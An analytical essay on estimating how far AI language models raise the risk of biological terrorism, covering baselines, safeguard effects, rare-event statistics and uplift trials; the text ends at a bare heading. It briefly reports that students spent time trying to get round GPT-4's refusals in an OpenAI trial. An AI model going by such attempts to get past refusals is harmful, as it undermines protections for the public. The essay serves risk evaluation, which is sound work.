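"Model X" can mean the model people use or the same model with its safeguards removed for testing. OpenAI first tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to approximate the most a determined adversary could get from the model. If the result crosses a threshold, the company then assesses the "residual" risk of the planned release with its safeguards in place. Anthropic also reports the risk that remains after its protections are applied.

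Suppose that Model X without safeguards would raise the annual risk from 0.30 to 0.36 percent, a relative increase of 20 percent, and that its safeguards prevent three quarters of that increase. As deployed, the model raises the risk to 0.315 percent, a relative increase of 5 percent. The safeguards therefore lower the annual risk by 0.045 percentage points compared with deploying the model without them. The three quarters must be the share of added risk prevented, not the share of dangerous questions that a filter blocks. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much risk safeguards prevent, but a developer cannot determine this from a test of the filter.

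The figure without safeguards is the right one for deciding whether a model needs them. Using the figure with safeguards would be circular, because a well-protected model adds little risk and so seems to need no protection, and the developer then removes the safeguards that made the figure low. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards altogether for a different reason, which is that in early 2025 they considered virtually all safeguards inadequate or unreliable. For open-weight models, which the developer can neither monitor nor recall, they suggest a further margin, such as setting the threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

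A claim about how much a model's release has raised the risk of attack should account for its safeguards, because the public is exposed to the model as deployed. That can mean combining the risk from several versions. Anthropic, for example, has given some users access without the filters that block dangerous answers in real time, after checking their organisations' legitimacy and information security. The overall figure has to cover those users as well as the general public.

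Rival models need the same treatment. Suppose that another company already offers a model identical to Model X, with the same safeguards, so that the risk is 0.315 percent without Model X. Adding Model X without safeguards increases the risk by 14 percent, while adding it with safeguards doesn't increase the risk at all. If the rival's model has no safeguards, the baseline is 0.36 percent, and Model X adds no risk whether or not it has safeguards. OpenAI has this situation in mind when it says that another developer's unprotected release could limit how much its own safeguards reduce risk.

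### Who uses the model, and for what

In a trial, the experimenter gives the model to everyone in the test group. Outside, some would-be attackers can't get access, some prefer another product, and some never think of using a chatbot. If the model multiplies the success of those who use it by k, and they account for a share a of the pathway's baseline risk, then the risk on that pathway is multiplied by:

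m = 1 + a(k − 1)

For example, if the model doubles users' success and they account for 40 percent of the risk from lone actors, that risk rises by 40 percent, not 100. If lone actors account for a tenth of overall risk, overall risk rises by 4 percent instead of 10. Using the share of people for a would be a mistake. If four in ten would-be attackers use the model but they are the least competent, they might account for only a tenth of the baseline risk from lone actors, and overall risk would then rise by 1 percent.

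Take-up also depends on the comparison world. Someone who switches to Model X from an equally good rival adds nothing to the risk, even though they are a new user for the company. A free or easier-to-use model could attract people who would otherwise have used none, even if it scores no better than its competitors in tests.

Language models may also reduce the risk by helping researchers develop vaccines or helping public health agencies detect outbreaks sooner. Suppose a model makes attacks 20 percent more frequent, but better defences reduce the deaths from each attack by 10 percent. Expected deaths are then multiplied by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, an increase of 8 percent. If defences instead reduced deaths per attack by about 17 percent, expected deaths would not change.

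The comparison world has to be the same for the benefits as for the harms. If attackers could have turned to a rival's model, so could vaccine researchers, so a company cannot measure its model's harms against today's market and the benefits against a world with only search engines. Both estimates also have to assume the same safeguards, since filters that stop attackers may also stop some researchers. The timing may differ, because an attacker might benefit within months, whereas a vaccine that a model helped design could take years to reach people.

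An estimate of overall risk should subtract the defensive benefits, but it should also show the increase before subtracting them. Otherwise a confident guess about future vaccines could cancel out a well-measured danger. Anthropic's policy is to assess the risk first and then explain whether it thinks the benefits justify it.

### Reporting both a fixed and a moving baseline

A fixed year gives everyone the same starting point, and a company can't lower its figure by pointing to a rival's latest release. It also makes the ratchet visible, because the increases accumulate. But it becomes less useful for judging individual models as time passes. In the example of ten releases, every model from the third onwards exceeds the 20 percent limit, including one that adds no risk beyond that of its predecessors. The choice of year is also somewhat arbitrary, and experimenters will find it increasingly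 hard to recreate the tools of 2021 or 2023 for a control group.

A moving baseline, which includes whatever else is available at the time, shows what would happen if one developer held back. But it requires knowing about other companies' models and safeguards, which those companies may not disclose, and it can be out of date within weeks. It also allows total risk to climb without any single developer being responsible for much of it.

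Developers should therefore report both, and give each with and without safeguards. For Model X, using the invented risks of 0.24 percent with the AI models of 2023 and 0.30 percent with everything else now available, the result would look like this:

| | Without Model X's safeguards | As deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk with Model X | 0.36% | 0.315% |
| Increase over a world with the AI models of 2023 | 50% | 31% |
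| Increase over a world with everything else now available | 20% | 5% |

Of the 31 percent increase, 25 points came from other companies' models that were already available before Model X, and Model X added the remaining 6. Model X's contribution, 0.015 percentage points of risk, appears as 5 percent in the row below because the baseline there is higher. A company deciding whether to release Model X as planned would look mainly at the 5 percent, and at the 20 percent when deciding how much protection the model needs. A government considering a rule for the whole industry would look at the 31 percent, which could keep growing even if every later release added only 5 percent.

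## Estimating the risk before the model is counted

The published baselines quoted earlier, 0.3 percent a year from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and 0.15 percent from Righetti's model, are both based on judgement rather than counts of past attacks.

### What thirty quiet years can show

Righetti notes that a deliberate terrorist epidemic has not yet occurred, but a wide range of yearly risks could have produced that record. If the yearly risk is p and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 30 years without an event is (1 − p)^30. That chance is 5 percent when p is 9.5 percent, so 9.5 percent is the upper 95 percent limit on the yearly risk. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n after n years without an event, which gives 10 percent here.

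So the record makes it unlikely that the risk is much above one epidemic a decade, but it barely helps distinguish between the lower values that people argue over. The chance of thirty years without such an epidemic is 74 percent if the yearly risk is 1 percent, 89.7 percent if it is 0.36 percent, and 91.4 percent if it is 0.30 percent. If someone first thought 0.36 and 0.30 percent were equally likely, the record would lead them to favour 0.30 percent by 50.5 to 49.5.

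Going further back doesn't help much. It would take 1,000 years without an event to lower the limit to 0.3 percent, and viruses were unknown for most of the last 1,000 years. Even the past 30 years are a doubtful guide, because laboratory work has become easier over that time. The baseline for a new model also has to describe a coming year in which rival models are available.

Some formulas produce an estimate from zero events by adding imaginary data. Laplace's rule of succession adds one year with an event and one without, which gives 1/32, or 3.1 percent a year. Another common formula adds half a year of each, which gives 0.5/31, or 1.6 percent. Both estimates are several times the survey's 0.3 percent, and they differ by a factor of two only because Laplace's rule adds more imaginary data.

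### How long it would take to see a 20 percent change

One might hope to skip the baseline and measure the change directly, by counting catastrophic attacks in a period without the model and in an equally long period with it. Suppose we expect N attacks in the first period and 1.2N in the second, a gap of 0.2N. If attacks occur independently, the variance of each count equals its mean, so the standard deviation of the gap is √(N + 1.2N), or √(2.2N). For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, the gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations wide:

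0.2N = 2.80 × √(2.2N)

N = 2.80² × 2.2 / 0.2² ≈ 431

That means about 430 catastrophic attacks in the first period and 520 in the second. At 0.3 percent a year, each period would last about 144,000 years, and the two together would last roughly as long as our species has existed. An observer who already knew the baseline exactly would need only the second period, but would still have to watch for about 69,000 years. Detecting even a doubling of the risk would take two periods of almost 8,000 years each.

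Counting catastrophes will never show whether a developer is right to claim or deny that a model has raised the risk by 20 percent.

### Counting attempts instead

Attempts are more common than catastrophes, so analysts count attempts and then estimate how often one would succeed. Righetti uses a database of violent groups and individuals who tried to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of its 581 attempts, 130 involved biological agents, and 26 of those (20 percent) succeeded in obtaining one. He also cites an older survey of the twentieth century with only 14 cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom (57 percent) acquired one. These rates depend heavily on what the compilers counted as an attempt, and quietly abandoned plots are much less likely to appear in either source than successful ones.

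Hardly any of these people were trying to start an epidemic. Righetti's interviewees mostly agreed that the wish to do so is exceptionally rare. Terrorists usually want attention or want to hurt a particular enemy, and they tend to prefer simple plots. A contagious disease could also kill their own side. But a few ideologies welcome mass death, people who act alone have fewer allies to worry about, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that an attack can happen without precedent. Several interviewees thought an attempt was plausible as a "once-in-a-generation" event.

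To turn this into a rate, Righetti uses four methods. The figures below are attempts per million people per year.

| Method | Rate | How Righetti reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons cases in which the person might have chosen an epidemic if able | about 0.01, for science graduates | an estimate |
| Analogy with plots to assassinate American presidents | about 0.1 | an estimate |
| Number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | a lower bound |
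| Survey of specialists and forecasters | 0.01 to 100, for science graduates | an upper bound |

Deciding which weapons cases are relevant requires judging what each person would have done with better skills. Righetti counts about two relevant cases in 30 years. He acknowledges that there may be undocumented cases, but also that engineering a virus is a very specific goal, and he treats these two considerations as cancelling out.

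The assassination figure is even rougher. Righetti thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than any of the other kinds of violence he considers, which include mass shootings, serial killings and suicides by pilots. But he also suspects that a great many attempts go unrecorded, so he assumes that epidemic plots worldwide are about as frequent as publicly listed plots by Americans to kill their president. The belief-based method covers only three ideologies, and ideology is only one reason people turn violent, so he treats its estimate as a lower bound. But some of the survey answers seemed so high to him that he wonders whether people misread the question.

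For science graduates, he uses 0.03 per million, roughly the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. For people with doctorates in laboratory biology, he uses a rate ten times higher, partly because people who are more likely to succeed are also more likely to try.

The estimated rate depends as much on the number of person-years as on the number of cases. Righetti divides his two weapons cases by 200 million person-years, but the 20 million science graduates in his model would live through 600 million in 30 years, which would cut the rate to about 0.003 per million person-years. He may be allowing for smaller numbers of graduates in the past. He divides the 32 assassination plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years. The American population accumulates that many in less than two years, so he is presumably counting only a much smaller group with scientific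 training. Counting all Americans since 1945 would give a rate nearer 0.002 than 0.1. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and the analogy gives no basis for preferring one.

The recorded cases may also be a small fraction of the real ones. American police forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they stop, and they sometimes prefer to keep a foiled plot quiet. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. He doesn't describe the evidence for their belief, and intending to use a toxin is quite different from trying to cause an epidemic. But if the gap is even roughly as large for epidemic plots, the public cases greatly undercount attempts.

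The rate also varies over time. Righetti points out that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and that media coverage can produce copycats. But the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda, though one might have expected it to.

If the attempt rate is ten times too high for every kind of actor, the risk with the model and the risk without it are both ten times too high, and the percentage increase stays the same. But the uncertainty differs between actors, so errors in their attempt rates can change the percentage. In the running example, lone actors contribute 0.03 of the 0.30 points of risk, so a model that doubles their risk adds 10 percent to the total. Righetti's range allows a tenfold error in either direction. If lone actors make ten times as many attempts,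 they contribute 0.30 of 0.57 points, and the same doubling adds 53 percent. If they make a tenth as many, it adds about 1 percent.

### Official estimates and their reception

Governments have faced the same problem with more money and better access. After the attacks of 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. For terrorism, the method usually multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. DHS used this approach to produce a bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006 and commissioned the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review it.

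The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, probability models that were more complicated than they needed to be, and far more detail than the data could support. It also questioned how the department had represented terrorists' behaviour.

The department promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to address the criticisms it found credible and substantiated. In a sharper technical reply, it objected that parts of the review strayed far from the committee's task of examining methods, and that many of the main recommendations had barely changed since an interim report. The complaint has some merit, because the National Academies based the interim report on briefings alone, but they did so because the department had not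 made its assessment available in time. These objections concern procedure, and the criticism about detail is harder to dismiss, because every stage added to a model requires another probability, and for most of these there was nothing to measure.

The Pentagon then asked JASON, a panel of scientists that advises it, about anticipating catastrophic terrorist attacks with little or no historical precedent. *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) summarises the argument of JASON's report, *Rare Events* (2009), that nobody can check a predictive model against events that have never occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Some people had proposed relaxing the normal standards of scientific testing so that such models could be used quickly. According to Inside Defense's *Known Unknowns*, JASON thought this was misguided because the threat will last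 for a long time and the research is as hard as predicting earthquakes.

JASON left one option open, which was to assume that rare events follow the pattern of more frequent ones. This can work for bombs and guns because thousands of attacks are on record, so a statistician can fit a curve to their death tolls and extend it to an attack larger than any yet seen. Biological attacks provide fewer than two dozen data points, and none started an epidemic. A poison's death toll depends largely on how much the attacker makes and spreads, but a contagious disease keeps spreading by itself, so there is little reason to expect the small attacks and the catastrophic ones to lie on the same curve.

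Expert opinion was the remaining option, and the best-known attempt to collect it is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). The American senator Richard Lugar asked 85 specialists about weapons of mass destruction, including the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The median answer was 10 percent for the next five years and 20 percent for the next ten. The average for ten years was 32.6 percent, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Because "numerous" was not defined, the answers can't be compared with estimates for epidemics that kill 100,000 people.

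No such attack followed. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reanalysed the survey for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and judged the respondents to be poor predictors. That seems fair for those who answered 90 percent but harsh for the median respondent, whose 20 percent forecast implied an 80 percent chance of no attack. Even if we combine the ten-year medians for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks (20, 20, 15 and 40 percent) and treat them as independent, the chance of avoiding all four was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6, or about one in three. A decade without an attack is therefore only weak evidence that the specialists were too pessimistic. Arms Control Wonk (2009) joked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year forecasts to hold up, but on those medians, five years without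 any of the four attacks was slightly more likely than not.

Perhaps the more useful lesson is how rarely people criticised the survey when they cited it. Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited it, and only 14 of them explicitly criticised its methods or results. Yet Lugar had warned that it was not a scientific poll, and he had chosen the specialists partly because he and his staff knew them. Many of the specialists also seem to have been guessing. Across the questions about attacks, answers of 50 to 59 percent were about three times as common as answers in the bands on either side, which suggests that some people wrote "50" to mean they didn't know.

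Lugar's report also put the combined risk of an attack with any of the four weapons at up to 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. Booker and colleagues could not see where these figures came from. Combining the median answers as if the attacks were independent gives 48 and 67 percent, so the figures may have been calculated this way rather than given by the specialists. Righetti's literature review repeats the 50 percent as the experts' estimate.

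### Attackers who adapt

Better data would not solve another problem: attackers, unlike earthquakes, make decisions. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this makes the reactor engineers' method generally unjustified for terrorism. A defender's probabilities reflect what the defender knows, but the attack depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the defender's own assessment. Suppose the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because their high ranking leads him to expect defences there, and the bottom two because they look too difficult, so he always chooses the third.

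The problem remains even if the assessment stays secret. In another invented example, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting either toll to 200,000. Under an ordinary assessment, the defender expects the attacker to choose B and guards heavily against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he will switch to A in the 40 percent of cases where it wouldn't. Guarding only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while guarding against both saves 576,000. The probability that the attacker chooses A is 0, 30 or 40 percent, depending on what he can investigate, and the defender can't tell which is correct from what he knows about the two plans.

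Better-informed attackers are not always more dangerous. If the attacker can investigate both plans, 28 percent of the time he learns that neither would work and doesn't attack.

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the method a year earlier. Ezell's group held that all probabilities, whether about terrorists or reactors, depend on what we currently know, and that expected loss is a useful first indicator of risk. Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations his group had already acknowledged in its paper. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had not refuted any of their examples.

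Both sides have a point, and they are partly discussing different uses of a probability. A probability can accurately summarize what a defender knows and still be a bad guide to where to place guards. An attacker's choice of target matters less for an estimate of overall risk, because the total includes every target. But the estimate does depend on whether people switch between pathways, or between trying and not trying. Suppose a model makes one route easier, so that attempts on it double and its contribution rises from 0.03 to 0.06 points. If half the newcomers would otherwise have tried another catastrophic route with the same prospects, overall risk rises by 0.015 points, or 5 percent instead of 10. An analyst would miss this switching by holding every other pathway fixed, or by forgetting that attackers can also read a published estimate of how much a model helps them.

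A baseline is still possible in principle. Brown and Cox accept that an analyst could model what attackers might learn and how they would respond. But such a model needs assumptions about people whom nobody has identified, and the single number it produces doesn't show how much the answer would change under different assumptions.

### What secret information could add

Governments know about plots that never reach the newspapers, so Righetti thinks they can narrow down the attempt rate better than outsiders can. Intelligence agencies could say whether the thirtyfold gap for the toxin is real and whether a similar gap exists for epidemics. They may also know how far foiled plotters got and whether those plotters had scientific training. Secret information is probably the best evidence on state programmes, whose buildings, budgets and staff can be observed, and it could greatly improve estimates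 of each actor's share of the risk.

The classified count of successful attacks is almost certainly zero, like the public count, because an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would hardly escape notice, although governments might hide or dispute its cause. Classified files also cover only the people whom someone detected, so a careful loner who told nobody and then gave up is missing from both the classified and public records.

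More cases can even mislead. Brown and Cox imagine a record in which 46 percent of type A attacks succeeded but only 11 percent of type B attacks did, so A looks more dangerous. The attackers know, but the totals don't show, that their elite members carried out nearly all the A attacks and very few of the B attacks. Elite members succeeded in 50 percent of A attacks and 91 percent of B attacks, and ordinary members in 5 and 10 percent, so B was easier for both groups. If the defender responds to the totals by strengthening defences against A, more attackers turn to B and more of them succeed. An intelligence agency might know which attackers were elite, but in their rejoinder Brown and Cox warn that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

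Secret information would help most in estimating the attempt rate, but even with it, detecting a change would take a long time. Righetti counts 13 people as having pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year. At that rate, detecting a 20 percent rise would take more than 1,000 years of records on each side of a model's release. If an agency secretly knew of ten genuine attempts every year and missed none, it would still need 43 years of records before the release and 43 after, with nothing else changing in that time.

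## Measuring how much a model helps people

The rise in risk depends partly on k, the number by which a model multiplies its users' chance of success. Researchers can study k experimentally in an uplift trial, which they can't do for the baseline, but the result depends heavily on how they set up the comparison.

### How a trial works

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from a biological field, so "novice" here means someone new to laboratory work, who may already know some biology. A computer program randomly assigned 77 of them to work with language models and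 the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use a model might have been more able or more determined from the start. Random assignment tends to even out such differences in large groups, but often not in groups of five.

To keep the control group from using language models, the researchers blocked every such tool that they knew of, including the AI answers on search pages. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. Four of the 76 people in the group still admitted afterwards to using AI occasionally. Both groups had four hours of training in how to use language models before the assignment. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers, so the trial measured something close to how much they help people without safeguards.

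A control group can also use an older model instead of the internet. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a pilot of this design on an AI research task rather than a biology one. Participants had eight hours to make a computer program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, and researchers don't have to recreate a world without chatbots.

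The task has to be a safe stand-in for dangerous work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) put safety first among their criteria for choosing a task. Their second criterion is what they call resolution, meaning that very few or no people in the control group can complete the task. If most of them can, there is little room to measure any benefit from the model. The task should also resemble work a real attacker would need to do, and it should break into segments so that someone who fails the first can still try the second.

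Time limits vary widely between trials. OpenAI's 2024 trial allowed five hours. Hong and colleagues allowed 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They also allowed unlimited attempts and banned homework.

Finally, whoever judges the results must not know which participants had the model. In the Active Site trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together before anyone assessed it. Laboratory tasks can be judged with objective tests, such as whether cells are alive. Written plans need expert graders with a marking scheme, and the marks reflect only what that scheme rewards.

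### Written plans in 2024

The first substantial trials tested people on written work. They used models now several generations old, so their results are out of date, but they had problems that later trials still have.

In January 2024 OpenAI reported a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half used only the internet. Each person answered five questions covering different stages of making a biological weapon, and graders scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI used a stricter threshold for significance because it made many comparisons, and it noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

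The experts and students had different versions of the model, so their results are not enough to conclude that experts gained more. The experts' version answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals.

OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern and counted how many people reached it. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every question, but the increases were again not statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no firm basis for choosing 8 and that turning the results into a calibrated threshold for risk was difficult. It also pointed out that standard statistical tests guard mainly against false alarms, although for a warning system, missing a real danger may be far worse. With 100 participants, the trial could detect only very large effects, so it would probably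 have found no significant difference even if GPT-4 had helped moderately.

RAND published its 45-person exercise, mentioned earlier, the same month. In Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, teams of three played attackers and drew up plans, and experts then judged how workable the plans were. Because each of the 15 teams produced a joint plan, the effective sample was nearer 15 than 45. According to a second-hand report from AI CERTs, a certification company, the teams without a model scored an average of 0.22 points higher on a nine-point scale, a difference well within what chance would produce.

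RAND concluded in its abstract that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The experiment can't support that conclusion, because nobody measured how plans affect the risk of attack, and an experiment with 15 teams could easily have missed a real improvement in the plans. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the limitations of both studies made them more useful for designing better research than as definitive findings.

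### Trials in the laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran one of the first trials with real equipment, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days on a common, harmless procedure. Five worked with OpenAI's o1 model and five with only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the group with the model would still occur by chance about one time in four.

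After a second attempt, the paper gives the totals as four of five with the model and three of five without, though it also says that only one more person in the control group succeeded the second time, which would make two. By the paper's totals, the success rate with the model was three times the rate without it after one attempt, but only a third higher after two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The team concluded that the procedure had been too easy to reveal much, and that researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance in trials like this and concentrate on recording where and why people fail.

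Hong and colleagues had the opposite difficulty. Their participants worked on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models making it two and a half times as high.

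So few people finished the sequence that two more completions in the model group would have turned the 21 percent decline into an 18 percent improvement. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the model group to finish, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

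Other results were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. They fitted a statistical model to the results from all the tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5 percent.

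The team chose this analysis after seeing that completions were rare, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. But it uses the data much better than a comparison of four people with five. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gives some confidence that there was not a large effect, but that depends on what counts as large. Neither interval excludes a doubling of one actor's chances, which would matter a great deal to anyone estimating risk.

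Participants were poor judges of how much the models helped. Over the eight weeks, people without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Within the model group, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

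The later review of the transcripts by Rodriguez and colleagues shows how much the wrong answers hurt performance on one task. An early step required no laboratory skill, only working out on a computer which of the supplied materials to use. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as getting this right because they had requested the correct materials. But many had also requested several others, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method when they began the lab work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41 percent), compared with 16 percent of the whole group of 77.

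If everyone who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 people would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the models' mistakes may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, it suggests that better advice on a single step, which 2026 models give more often, could have produced a visible benefit.

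No group appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models, or one with experienced biologists. Anthropic has tested biologists with doctorates on written tasks using a 2026 model, and those with the model scored well above those with only the internet. Experts matter because they start from a much higher chance of success. Suppose a model triples a novice's chance from 0.1 to 0.3 percent and raises an expert's from 10 to 15 percent. The expert's gain is 25 times as large in percentage points, although the novice's is far larger as a ratio. If experts and novices make equally many attempts, nearly all the added risk comes from the experts.

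### Difference, ratio or odds ratio

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without. In the computer-based trial, 57 people worked through eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The paper also reports that accuracy rose from about 5 percent without a model to just over 17 percent with one, a ratio of about 3.4.

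The 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 5 percent is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. When success is very rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two probabilities, but the difference grows as success becomes more common. With a starting accuracy of 50 percent, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to 81 percent, which is only 1.6 times as high.

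The results of the published trials look quite different depending on the measure. In this table, the odds ratio for Zhang and colleagues is the one they published, and the others are calculated from the numbers of people who succeeded.

| Trial and outcome | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy across all problems | about 5% | about 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 4.16 |
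| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3 | 6 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, after two attempts | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.33 | 2.7 |

The first two rows have nearly the same difference in percentage points, but one ratio is almost three times the other. A risk model multiplies probabilities together, so it needs the ordinary ratio. Using an odds ratio instead exaggerates the effect of any model that helps, slightly for rare outcomes and badly for common ones. If a trial reports both success rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

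Two other features of the trial by Zhang and colleagues affect how far its ratio applies. The ten participants without a technical background alternated between working with and without models by a fixed rule, not at random. The benefit also disappeared in one exercise where the researchers gave everyone a key published paper, with the model group scoring 0.534 and the control group 0.582. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result hard to interpret, but it fits the researchers' explanation that much of the models' value came from finding the right information.

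### Why a higher score is not a higher probability

Nobody knows how much each mark changes the probability of success, so a score can't be converted into a probability. OpenAI's average gain of 0.88 could mean that 88 in every 100 people moved from 3 out of 10 to 4, which would leave all of them with answers that don't work, or that 88 in 100 moved from 9 to 10, the only mark that in principle stood for a successful step. The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but very few people scored 9 or 10 on most of the questions, so the truth was probably closer to the first.

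Ratios of scores are worse still, because they depend on where the scale begins. OpenAI's scale ran from 1 to 10. Someone who went from 2 to 4 doubled their score, but if the scale had run from 0 to 9, the same improvement would have been from 1 to 3, which triples it. Percentages of people who succeed don't have this problem, which is one reason to prefer laboratory tasks with a clear pass or fail.

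Pass rates cannot exceed 100%, though, which limits the ratio a study can measure. More than half of Hong's control group managed to grow cells, so even a model that got everyone through would have achieved a ratio of only 1.8. If a real attacker faced a harder version that one in a hundred could manage alone, the same model might multiply success many times over. If nobody in the control group can do the task, the ratio is undefined. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can do without help. Such tasks are good for discovering whether a model helps, but a risk model also requires an estimate of how much it helps, which is easier to get when a reasonable number of people succeed without help.

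Trials also cover only part of the work. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. This could understate a model's effect if models help people plan and organise, which the trial barely tested, or overstate it if they are least useful for the parts left out.

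The participants were volunteers who earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. Of the 153, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Someone intent on mass murder might persist longer, or might be less capable and less stable than a Boston undergraduate. A trial measures the effect of access to a model, whereas k describes people who actually use one. Use varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of words) over the eight weeks, and four in ten of the model group never showed the model a picture of their work. A more practised user might have benefited more from the model.

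A longer trial could raise or lower the ratio. If each attempt at a task has a 20 percent chance of success without a model and 60 percent with one, as on the first attempt at Los Alamos, the ratio for a single attempt is 3. After five independent attempts, 67 percent of people would have succeeded without the model and 99 percent with it, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. But if the chances per attempt are 0.1 and 0.3 percent, the ratio after five attempts is still almost exactly 3. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually. If so, their model group, which was ahead at nearly every step, would have extra completions later.

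Trials also go out of date. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the newest model their participants had used was six months old. Exam scores are available much sooner, but they measure the model without a person using it. On the virology troubleshooting test mentioned earlier, experts averaged 22 percent and novices with mid-2025 models 28 percent, according to Hindustan Times, while the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. Nobody has measured how much of that improvement a novice could use.

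### Epoch AI's critique of company evaluations

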